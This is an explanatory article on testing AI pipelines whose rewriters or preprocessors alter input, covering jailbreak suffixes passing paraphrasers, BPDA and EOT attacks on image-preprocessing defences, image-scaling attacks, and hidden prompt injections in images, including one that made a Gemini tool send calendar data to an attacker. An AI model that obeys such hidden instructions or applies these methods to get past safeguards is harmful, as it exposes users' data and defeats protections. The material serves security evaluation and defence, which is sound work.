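# Testing the robustness of AI pipelines that rewrite or preprocess input before it reaches the model

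## What changes when something stands between the user and the model

Many AI systems change or screen a user's input before the main model receives it. An image classifier may shrink or smooth a photograph, a chat service may paraphrase a message, an image generator may expand a short prompt, and a search assistant may reword a question before it looks for documents. To find out whether an attack that works on the model still works after such a step, security researchers have to test the pipeline, meaning the whole chain of components from the user's input to the output the user receives. The target model is the main model, whose behaviour the attacker wants to change. An intermediary is any component between the user and the target model that changes or screens the input. A rewriter is an intermediary that replaces a text with a new text, usually by using a language model, while a preprocessor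 applies a fixed or random transformation such as resizing or compression.

Suppose a user types "cheap dinner for four, no nuts" into a chat service that has a rewriter. The rewriter expands this into a request for an inexpensive, nut-free recipe for four people, with quantities and cooking times. The target model receives only the expanded request and writes a recipe. If the rewriter had dropped the part about nuts, the target model would have given a good answer to the wrong request, and no test of the target model alone would have found the fault. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report a real rewriter error in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They had ChatGPT paraphrase ordinary instructions before passing them to Vicuna, an open chat model. On rare occasions ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna,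 which received the answer as if the user had written it, thanked the user for the information.

The user's input x passes through an intermediary t before it reaches the target model f, so the model receives t(x) and the user receives f(t(x)). Testing the model alone measures f(x) instead. If there are several intermediaries in a row, t represents all of them together. If t involves randomness, the same x can produce a different t(x) on each run.

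*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis (Maloyan, 2026), similarly formalizes a language-model service as a sequence of transformations from the user through a prompt-engineering stage and the model core to the output. Defences can be placed at four points in this sequence. The user interface can filter and validate input and look for unusual query patterns. The prompt-engineering stage can transform a query into a safer form or add protective instructions. Developers can change the core's architecture or parameters, and a final filter can block or clean its output. The intermediaries occupy the first two points. The expression f(t(x)) leaves out the output filter, but an end-to-end evaluation includes it because the test submits input where a real user would and scores what the whole pipeline returns.

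### What can happen to an attack on the way

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output that its safety training should prevent. Jain and colleagues experimented with jailbreaks that consisted of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking tokens that an optimizer had selected to stop the model from refusing. Their tests include an example of nearly everything an intermediary can do to such an input.

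A model that paraphrases the user's input can refuse the request, remove the attack, or pass the attack on intact. ChatGPT, used as the paraphraser, sometimes declined to restate a harmful request, so the attack had to get past the safety training of two models. In most cases, ChatGPT restated the request in clean English without the adversarial suffix, and Vicuna then refused as it normally would. But when the paraphraser was an open Llama 2 model and the attacker had full access to it, the researchers found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string.

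The intermediary may also turn the attack into a different input that still succeeds. A paraphrase that removes the optimized suffix still contains the harmful request, and Alpaca-7B, which complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix, also complied with most of the paraphrased ones. "Pass-through" is a convenient, though not established, term for any case in which the attack still has its intended effect on the target model after the intermediary has processed it, whether or not the wording has changed. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering, uses "survival" for a document's passage through each stage.

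An intermediary can also turn a harmless input, or an attack that fails on the model alone, into a successful attack, and testers easily miss this. Jain and colleagues also tried retokenization, which breaks a text into smaller pieces than the model usually receives ("studying" becomes "study" and "ing"), to disrupt the suffix. This weakened the suffix on Vicuna, but it also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokenization but not in the broken-up form. The effect was small and uneven. Compliance rose from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, another open model, and fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. The paraphraser turned none of the failed attacks on Vicuna into successes. Still, a tester who replays only attacks that already beat the model will never see an intermediary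 make a failing input succeed, so the test set also needs failed attacks and ordinary requests.

### Why the model's own robustness does not settle the matter

An attacker who goes through the pipeline can reach f only with texts that t can produce, whereas one with direct access can submit any input. So if f behaved acceptably on every possible input, no intermediary could make it misbehave, but nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition. Evaluations of f cover a finite set of attacks, or small changes to known inputs, and t can move an input outside the range that evaluators tested. A plausible explanation of the retokenization result is that familiar requests reached f in an unfamiliar form.

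A lemma that Maloyan proves makes the dependence precise. Let R stand for the expected share of inputs on which no small change to the input alters a component's output. For two deterministic components applied in order, first t and then f,

R(f∘t) ≥ R(t),

where f∘t is the pipeline. The proof is short. If t gives the same output for x and for every close variant of x, then f receives the same text each time and returns the same result. The target model can merge different outputs of t into one result, but it cannot split identical ones.

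R(f) does not appear in the inequality, and the pipeline can do far better or far worse than the measured result for f. Suppose the target model's answer never changes when someone edits a single word of its input, but a prompt expander in front of it turns a five-word request into a paragraph. Changing one word of the request may then produce a quite different paragraph, and the model's tolerance of one-word edits no longer applies. Conversely, if a rewriter reduces every rewording of a request to one standard sentence, a fragile target model receives the same input each time and its fragility never shows.

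The lemma is a weak guarantee in practice. It requires deterministic components, but many rewriters sample their output at random. "Robust" here means only that the output stays the same, so a system that reliably gives the same harmful answer would count as perfectly robust. Maloyan's related bound on vulnerability also covers only small perturbations, and the thesis explicitly excludes jailbreaks and prompt injection from it.

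Where the pipeline includes a search step, a change in the query reaches the target model both directly and through the documents the search returns. Maloyan bounds the sensitivity of such a system by K(docs) × K(search) + K(query). K(search) is the largest factor by which the search step can magnify a change in the query, while K(docs) and K(query) are the largest factors by which the model can magnify changes in the documents and the query. If, to use invented figures, the search step can magnify a change fourfold, and the model can double a change in the documents but leaves a change in the query the same size, the bound for the system is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, against 1 for the direct route alone. The example shows how a component that the model's evaluators never examined can dominate the behaviour of the whole system. For real neural networks, however, nobody can usually calculate these factors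 exactly, and estimates from samples carry no guarantee.

An intermediary also gives attackers another target, as the Llama 2 paraphraser showed. Maloyan derives a failure probability of 1 − (1 − V)^d for a chain of d components that each fail under attack with probability V. Three components that each fail 10% of the time give about 27%. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that no later component repairs an earlier one's error. A well-chosen defence is meant to make such repairs, and if repair is possible, the formula gives an upper limit. Testing is needed to determine whether a given intermediary mostly repairs errors or mostly adds a weak point.

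### Where attackers stand and what they know

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In a pipeline, where the attacker's input enters matters as much as the attacker's skill. Attacks on image classifiers had traditionally assumed an attacker who could alter the image after the preprocessing filter, so that it went straight into the network. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) considers an attacker placed before the filter, such as one who has compromised the camera, more realistic. In the notation above, the older assumption means testing f on an input of the attacker's choice, and the newer one means testing f(t(x)). In the paper's experiments, simple smoothing filters sharply reduced the effect of every attack made from before the filter.

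In language-model systems, the attacker may be someone other than the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes "query access", where the attacker submits input to the system as a user would, from "resource control", where the attacker modifies documents or web pages that the model will read at runtime. Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the attacker places instructions in that content so that the model follows them instead of its user's. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

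A user who attempts a jailbreak has to get text through the rewriter. The system may not rewrite a planted document at all, but it has to find the document first, and a rewriter that changes the search query changes which documents the system finds. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tracks a planted document through retrieval and reranking, the step that reorders search results by relevance, before it reaches the model that writes the answer. An edit meant to influence that model can ruin the document's match with the query, causing the attack to fail at retrieval. Testers who give the document directly to the model assume that it would have got through retrieval and reranking.

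Attackers are usually classed by how much they know about the system: all of it (white-box), part of it (gray-box), or only its outputs (black-box). Pipelines make gray-box access common because a company may run a publicly available model f behind a private rewriter t, so the attacker knows f in full and almost nothing about t. Jain and colleagues argued that gray-box robustness is the sensible goal for language models and white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal", partly because anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safety training with further training and doesn't need a jailbreak. Their position is reasonable for a hosted service, but it makes the defence depend on keeping the rewriter secret, and a secret prompt or an off-the-shelf paraphraser may not stay secret for long.

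Attackers' budgets also differ enormously. The attack that Jain and colleagues tested against used 513,000 model evaluations across two models. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) allows its attacker 10 queries to a fact-checking pipeline, each returning only the final verdict. A success rate measured under one of these budgets is weak evidence of the rate under the other.

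### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is created without regard to the defence and then replayed against it, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimized with that particular defence in mind. A suffix optimized on f and then sent through t is static with respect to t, however much computation went into it. An adaptive attacker includes t in the search, looking for an x such that t(x) has the desired effect.

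NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, because the attacker knows which mitigations are in place, but an attack can be adaptive without white-box access. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the adaptive attacker has black-box access. It observes the result of running the defended system, revises the injection, and tries again. The static attacks in that study were the fixed templates built into AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Several defences that stopped most of the template attacks, among them PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through as many as 50.0% of the adaptive attacks. That result concerns prompt-injection defences in general, not rewriters specifically, but the same approach applies to rewriters because an attacker can learn from any intermediary that returns observable results.

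Researchers commonly test defences by replaying old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes this use of fixed sets of known jailbreaks and injections, which worked on some earlier model when they were published, and calls for tests with human attackers as well as automated ones. A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a new rewriter makes the pipeline robust, since the rewriter may only be disrupting the exact strings in that set.

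### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain words, or another model. For n harmful goals p₁ … pₙ, with an attack input xᵢ written for each, the rate for the pipeline is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(f(t(xᵢ)); pᵢ),

where J is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge in this way, with the response scored against the original harmful request. In a pipeline that detail decides results. If a rewriter turns a request for a dangerous recipe into a request for a safety leaflet, the target model will answer helpfully, and a judge who compares the answer with the rewritten text will record full compliance.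 Compared with what the attacker wanted, the attempt failed.

The ASR also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. If a single response to some prompt succeeds with probability 0.01, at least one of 392 responses succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and obtained an ASR of 0.83 when one success in 50 was enough. If a rewriter samples its output, results can vary further because each retry may give the model a different t(x). A comparison between the model and the pipeline is fair only if both get the same number of tries.

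Judges also make mistakes, and these may not cancel out when the two rates are compared. If a judge recognizes a true success with probability TPR and mistakes a failure for a success with probability FPR, and the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. An intermediary that changes the style or length of the target model's answers could produce a gap of that size without stopping any attacks, so the judge's error rates need to be checked separately on outputs produced with and without the intermediary.

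## Image preprocessing as a defence, 2017 to 2022, and why its first tests misled

Researchers ran the first large body of preprocessor tests on image classifiers. These tests avoid most of the problems of using judges, because every test image has a correct label and the tester only has to count how many the classifier still gets right. Many of the early results greatly overstated the defences' robustness, because the attacks did not properly account for the preprocessor.

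An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker usually finds the change by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the classifier's error. Because the resulting pattern is faint and finely tuned, many researchers expected JPEG compression, denoising or random resizing to destroy it while leaving the picture clear enough for the classifier to recognize.

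*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five preprocessors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three simple ones were random cropping and rescaling, reducing colour depth to three bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the picture. Total variance minimization keeps about half the pixels, chosen at random, and computes the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting replaces each piece of the picture with a similar patch from a database of a million clean ones, so none of the attacker's pixels remain.

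Without a preprocessor, the four attacks in the study nearly always fooled the classifier. When the classifier averaged its predictions over 30 random crops, it labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images. Retraining the network on transformed images helped more. With retraining, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks made on the original network, but accuracy on clean images fell to about 70%. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

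Guo and colleagues tested their defence against a gray-box attacker who knew the network's architecture and parameters but not the defence, so the attacks were not adapted to the preprocessor. They had criticized other defences because an attacker who knew of them could alter the attack. They expected their own defence to resist such an attacker because its two best preprocessors were random and had no usable derivative, but they left attacks designed to circumvent those preprocessors to future work.

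### A stalled optimizer is not a robust model

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that an attack that follows the gradient fails when the gradient carries no useful information, and that a defence can cause this failure while leaving the model as easy to fool as before. This effect is called gradient obfuscation. It can arise when a preprocessor contains a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, or when the preprocessor is random, so that a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. A very long chain of computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

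A one-dimensional example shows how rounding stalls the attacker. Let t round its input to the nearest tenth, let the model compute f(z) = 10z − 5.5, and suppose that the attacker wants a positive score. At x = 0.52, t(x) is 0.5 and the score is −0.5. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole pipeline is

f′(t(x)) × t′(x) = 10 × 0 = 0,

because a tiny change to 0.52 still rounds to 0.5. The gradient gives the attacker no direction in which to move. Yet 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and scores +0.5, so a successful input lies only 0.04 away.

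Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) as a remedy. The attacker replaces t′ with the derivative of a smooth function s that roughly matches t. Many image preprocessors return a picture close to the one they received, so s(x) = x often works, and its derivative is 1. The estimated slope at x = 0.52 becomes 10 × 1 = 10, so the attacker increases x, and a step to 0.56 flips the score.

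The attacker makes this substitution only when computing the gradient and still takes the score from the real pipeline. This matters if, for example, the model is instead f(z) = 10z − 5.2. An attacker who left t out of both calculations would stop at x = 0.53, where 10 × 0.53 − 5.2 = 0.1, but the pipeline rounds 0.53 to 0.5 and returns −0.2. An attacker using BPDA sees the −0.2 and keeps going until x passes 0.55. Athalye and colleagues found that making the substitution for the score as well as the gradient was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

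For random preprocessors the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from earlier work that Athalye had led. The attacker stops trying to beat one particular draw of t and aims at the average result over all draws. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) × Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ … tₘ are m independent draws. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all draws give a slope of +6 and the other half a slope of −4. The true average is +1, but an attacker who relies on a single draw moves the wrong way half the time. The average of 100 draws points the wrong way less than 2% of the time. Against a preprocessor that is both random and non-differentiable, such as quilting, the attacker uses BPDA and EOT together.

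### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper. Not all seven were preprocessors; one randomly switched off neurons inside the network. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, which changed the network itself instead of adding a preprocessing step, and the attacks did not undercut their published claims.

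Attacks broke all five of Guo and colleagues' preprocessors. Accuracy with the strongest one dropped from over 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation its designers had considered, and the attackers could make the classifier give any wrong label they chose. After corresponding with the designers, the attackers conceded in their paper that quilting may hold up better against someone who does not know exactly how it works. Another defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. In its designers' tests, accuracy was still 32.8% under their strongest attack, and they had dismissed an attack covering many more random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten tries.

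An evaluator can often detect gradient obfuscation without building a new attack. A warning sign is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one, which should never happen. One ICLR defence, which recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box attack using examples made on a different model. The white-box attack was evidently broken, and BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random guessing that finds adversarial examples when a gradient-based attack can't, and an attack that doesn't always succeed even when it can change the image without limit.

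*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) found the same pattern when it tested six earlier preprocessing defences against BPDA. Five ended below 5% accuracy after 50 rounds. The paper proposed more obfuscation, in the form of stronger randomization that moves t(x) so far from x that the identity function no longer approximates t. This stopped the BPDA attack in the paper's tests. But BPDA can use any smooth function that resembles t, and the identity is just the most convenient choice, so the result is weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who looks for a closer match.

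Attackers can also account for a preprocessor without approximating its derivative. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, tried this on a traffic-sign classifier, with goals such as getting a stop sign classified as a 60 km/h limit. Smoothing filters neutralized three standard attacks, much as they did in Khalid and colleagues' 2021 experiments. The filter-aware attack computes the noise, compares the classifier's top five class probabilities with and without the filter, and adjusts the noise according to the difference. It caused the intended errors despite the filters, though the classifier's confidence was slightly lower. Stronger smoothing did not solve the problem, because averaging over more than about 32 neighbouring pixels began to erase features the classifier needed. These results come from one network and one dataset.

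### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

By 2020 nearly all proposed defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, most with such an evaluation, and circumvented them all. They needed no new technique, because the earlier evaluators had the right tools but had applied them badly or had reused an attack that worked on an older defence. Three of the thirteen were preprocessors, and each had a different fault in its evaluation.

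The first defence compressed and reconstructed each image to remove attacks that change a small number of pixels. Its designers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the bare classifier, which stopped working after compression. Tramèr and colleagues did not need BPDA because t was fully differentiable. They ran an existing attack on f(t(x)) and fooled the pipeline by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed to fool an undefended model.

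Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers recognized that an attacker must deal with the randomness, but their adaptive attack generated several complete attacks, each ineffective, and averaged their perturbations. This left roughly 57% accuracy, compared with 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the adaptive attack was weak. They instead averaged the gradient over the random blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without a preprocessor.

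ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, had received the most careful evaluation of the three, including BPDA. BPDA reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier without the preprocessor, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat robust, so much of the remaining protection did not come from the preprocessor. An evaluator who tests only the complete pipeline would wrongly credit the preprocessor with that protection.

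Random defences also make it harder to say what counts as a success. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified 5–10% of ordinary test images by chance, so anyone could "attack" it by submitting the same picture repeatedly. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes cleaning images with many small random steps guided by a generative model, therefore defines the defended classifier as an average,

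F(x) = E[f(t(x))],

and requires the attacker to estimate F from enough draws before claiming success. Evaluations had commonly used one draw, or between 10 and 30, and a lucky draw can make a failed attack look like a successful one. This definition suits a service that really does average its answers. If a deployed system runs the preprocessor once per request and lets the user retry, the attacker needs only one lucky draw.

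### What random preprocessing gains and what it costs

After these defeats, some designers concluded that their preprocessors had not been random enough. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that this was partly true. They repeated earlier attacks without EOT, using a single random draw at each step, and adjusted only settings such as the step size and the number of steps. Against Guo and colleagues' defence, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 100% for the EOT version, which had used 30,000. Against random resizing and padding, 200 computations were enough for 100%. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the random draws, and these defences had too little randomness to disrupt it. EOT helped only under heavy noise. In one such test with 1,000 computations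 each, attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with EOT and 34.8% without it.

Adding more randomness brings a different problem. A classifier that has never seen heavily distorted images labels ordinary ones badly, so designers retrain it on the preprocessor's output until the distortion no longer changes its answers. In the ideal case, the classifier is invariant to the preprocessor, meaning that for every image x and every random draw

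f(t(x)) = f(x).

The equation must then also hold for an attacked image x + δ, so f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ). Perfect invariance restores ordinary accuracy but removes the protection, because every attack that works on the model alone also works on the pipeline.

Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simple classification task. Each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The preprocessor adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The table gives their formulas' results for σ = 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

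| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Preprocessor, classifier not adjusted | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Preprocessor, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, majority vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Adding the preprocessor without adjusting the classifier lowers the total share of correct answers under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. It still looks like an improvement in the third column, which, like many papers, counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. That measure excludes many borderline inputs, which the classifier now gets wrong even without an attack. Adjusting the classifier recovers some accuracy and loses some of the apparent robustness. Majority voting cancels the noise, so the classifier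 behaves as if it had no defence.

Experiments on real images support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues combined six random transformations from BaRT, a defence that took other researchers three years to break, and tested a classifier before and after retraining it on the transformed images. Retraining raised its accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They accept that random preprocessing hinders an attacker who has few queries and does not know the transformations, unless the attacker can first infer what the preprocessor does. Randomized smoothing also remains a valid way to certify, using noise, that no small change can alter a particular answer.

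### Is a more expensive attack a better defence?

One reply from the designers of preprocessors was that nobody should rely on a preprocessor alone. *Shield* (2018), a defence based on JPEG compression, is explicitly meant as one layer among several. Layering is normal practice in security, but Athalye and colleagues noted that a combination of such defences is usually not much stronger than the strongest one in it.

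The other reply was that a defence is useful if it increases the computation an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues rejected this for images, arguing that robustness has not increased if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. Jain and colleagues took the opposite view for language models. The optimizer they studied needs five or six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical image attack, so a defence that multiplies that computation may make the attack impractical. The two positions are compatible if the increase is judged against how much computation an attacker would actually use. A thirtyfold increase is trivial for an attack that needs a few hundred gradient computations, but may not be for one that needs half a million model evaluations. Still, a claim that a defence increases the computation needed holds only for the best attack known at the time.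 Gao and colleagues' attack on the Guo defence needed a thirtieth of the computation that researchers had previously used.

Diffusion-based purification is the hardest case for this argument. A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise step by step. The defence DiffPure, published in 2022, runs each input through such a process before classification. It builds on the idea behind PixelDefend, an ICLR 2018 defence that used an older kind of generative model to move a suspicious image towards a more probable one. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy and thought it impractical to attack the complete pipeline, because the computation was long and the gradients vanished. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. DiffPure's computation is also long, and it is random as well. Gao and colleagues wrote that fully assessing its robustness would take substantial effort because it is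 complex and needs so much computation.

In 2023 Jain and colleagues described DiffPure as not yet broken, but cited two analyses as hints that it was insecure and merely took too much computation to attack. That doesn't establish that diffusion-based purification is robust in 2026, particularly when computation was the main obstacle. Current evidence would have to come from an attack on the whole pipeline, with enough random draws and steps that adding more of either no longer lowers the accuracy.

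## The preprocessor as part of the target, 2019 to 2025

Guo and colleagues, and the designers who followed them, put preprocessors in front of classifiers to stop attacks, but most preprocessors are there only to convert input into a form the model accepts. For example, a classifier that needs images of 224 by 224 pixels cannot accept a large photograph, so the surrounding software shrinks or crops it first. Few developers give that step much thought. From 2019 onwards, researchers showed that an attacker can target the preprocessor instead of the model, and that a tester who overlooks the preprocessor can get a badly wrong estimate of the pipeline's robustness.

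### Images that change when they shrink

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a 672 by 224 pixel image of a sheep that became an image of a wolf when a sample program from the deep-learning framework Caffe shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier labelled the smaller image "White Wolf", which was correct for the input it received. The fault lay in the preprocessor t. A better classifier f would not have helped, because the correct label for t(x) was the wrong label for the original image x.

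The attack is easiest to understand with nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, which copies one source pixel for each pixel of the smaller image and discards the rest. If a row of nine pixels shrinks to three, the result might consist of pixels 2, 5 and 8. An attacker who changes only those three controls the whole output, while the other six still show the original picture. Changes are easier to hide in larger images because resizing keeps a smaller share of their pixels. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about 4.8% of them, and a person can easily miss scattered changes to so few.

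Other resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of source pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a bound that covers all of them. Let β be the factor by which the image shrinks and σ the width of the window in source pixels, with subscripts for the horizontal and vertical directions. The share r of source pixels that affect the result then satisfies

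r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ).

Nearest-neighbour resizing has σ = 1. Bilinear resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow has σ = 2, so at most 19% of the pixels in the same photograph affect the resized image. The attacker usually cannot change σ but can raise β by submitting a larger image.

The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size. Commercial image-recognition services reveal neither, so Xiao and colleagues worked both out by trial. They considered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods, and covered them with 150 probe images that each tested four combinations. They then made 935 attack images from photographs of things other than sheep. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every image. Microsoft Azure's results were less clear-cut.

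Quiring and colleagues tested whether an image-scaling attack could produce the wrong picture after resizing and keep that picture hidden beforehand. With the classifier VGG19, the attack succeeded against nearly every resizing method they tried in three popular libraries. Its lowest success rate was 87%, against bilinear resizing in the Pillow library. To test whether the picture stayed hidden, they showed attack images to 36 people. Most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once the shrink factor exceeded five. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because Pillow widens its window as the shrink factor grows and the attacker has to alter far more pixels.

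One defence is therefore to use a resizing method that takes every pixel into account, such as area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block equally. But this leaves faint traces of the attack, which sometimes cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours. An attacker has to change about half the pixels in the neighbourhood to control that median, and people can see the change. The filter's running time grows with the square of the shrink factor.

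These defences are better justified than those Athalye and colleagues broke. A resizing algorithm is short and fully known, so the researchers could work out which pixels an attacker has to control. Nobody can do this for a neural network. The guarantee covers only attacks that work through a sparse set of influential pixels, a limit that became important when the same idea was applied to language models.

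### Hidden instructions in AI assistants

Many language models now accept images and read any text in them, so an attacker can hide a written instruction in an image the way earlier attackers hid a picture of a wolf. The security firm Trail of Bits tried this on commercial products in August 2025, using full-size images that looked harmless but revealed a readable prompt injection when the systems shrank them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports that the attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

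The most serious demonstration used the command-line tool, which the researchers had connected to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other apps. When the user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, its hidden instruction made the system send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Two conditions outside the model made this possible. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, and the default Zapier configuration approved every action without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the shrunken one, so even a careful user would not have seen the instruction.

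Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing method before attacking it, as Xiao and colleagues had done. The firm advised developers to avoid downscaling and limit the size of uploads rather than rely on finding the least vulnerable method. If a system has to transform an image, it said, the user should see the exact version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. The firm considered general protection against prompt injection the strongest defence, in particular a rule that text in an image can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

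These demonstrations succeeded but did not include success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates for a method that repeatedly adjusts the image based on the target model's answers. The method succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across several shrink factors, compared with an average of 32.1% for static attacks.

The success of these attacks also depends heavily on how far the image shrinks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images with hidden text and submitted them to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack counted as a success if the model reported the text after the image shrank but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The criterion depends only on the models'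 answers, so it doesn't establish that a person would have missed the text at full size.

Agents read the hidden text much more often than they acted on it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages that AI agents were browsing, the agent using Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% at baseline. For GPT-4o the figures were 30.33%, 3.67% and 1.67%. A test that measured only whether the model could read the instruction would have greatly overstated the danger to the whole agent.

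Zhao and colleagues' defence tests support Trail of Bits' doubts about choosing a safer resizing method. On a separate set of 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area resampling, which had worked well against the earlier attacks. Median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking did no better. A likely reason is that these images carry the text in their broad pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves, rather than in a few isolated pixels.

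A detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions did much better. It rejects the image if text appears only in the smaller versions, and it cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 test images. When the attackers had access to the detector and retrained their image generator once to evade it, the detector still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 clean images, but that is a small sample. One round of retraining is also a mild test by the standards of Tramèr and colleagues.

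### A resizer that looks like a defence

In all these attacks the preprocessor helped the attacker. It can also hinder an attack that ignores it, and a tester may then mistake the failed attack for evidence of robustness. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how large this error can be. They attacked ResNet-18, a standard classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The attacker could submit any image but saw only the returned label, and usually had 5,000 queries per photograph.

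An attack's strength can be measured by the average size of the change it needs to make to an image, with a smaller change meaning a stronger attack. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A standard attack needed an average change of 3.7 against the classifier alone and 28.5 against a pipeline that first ran the image through a preprocessor, which had not been added for security.

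Part of the gap came from poor settings. The figure of 28.5 matches their result for HopSkipJump, one of the four attacks they tested, using its default step size on images shrunk from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour resizing. The best step size they tried reduced the change to 16.5, still more than four times the 3.6 that the tuned attack needed against the classifier alone.

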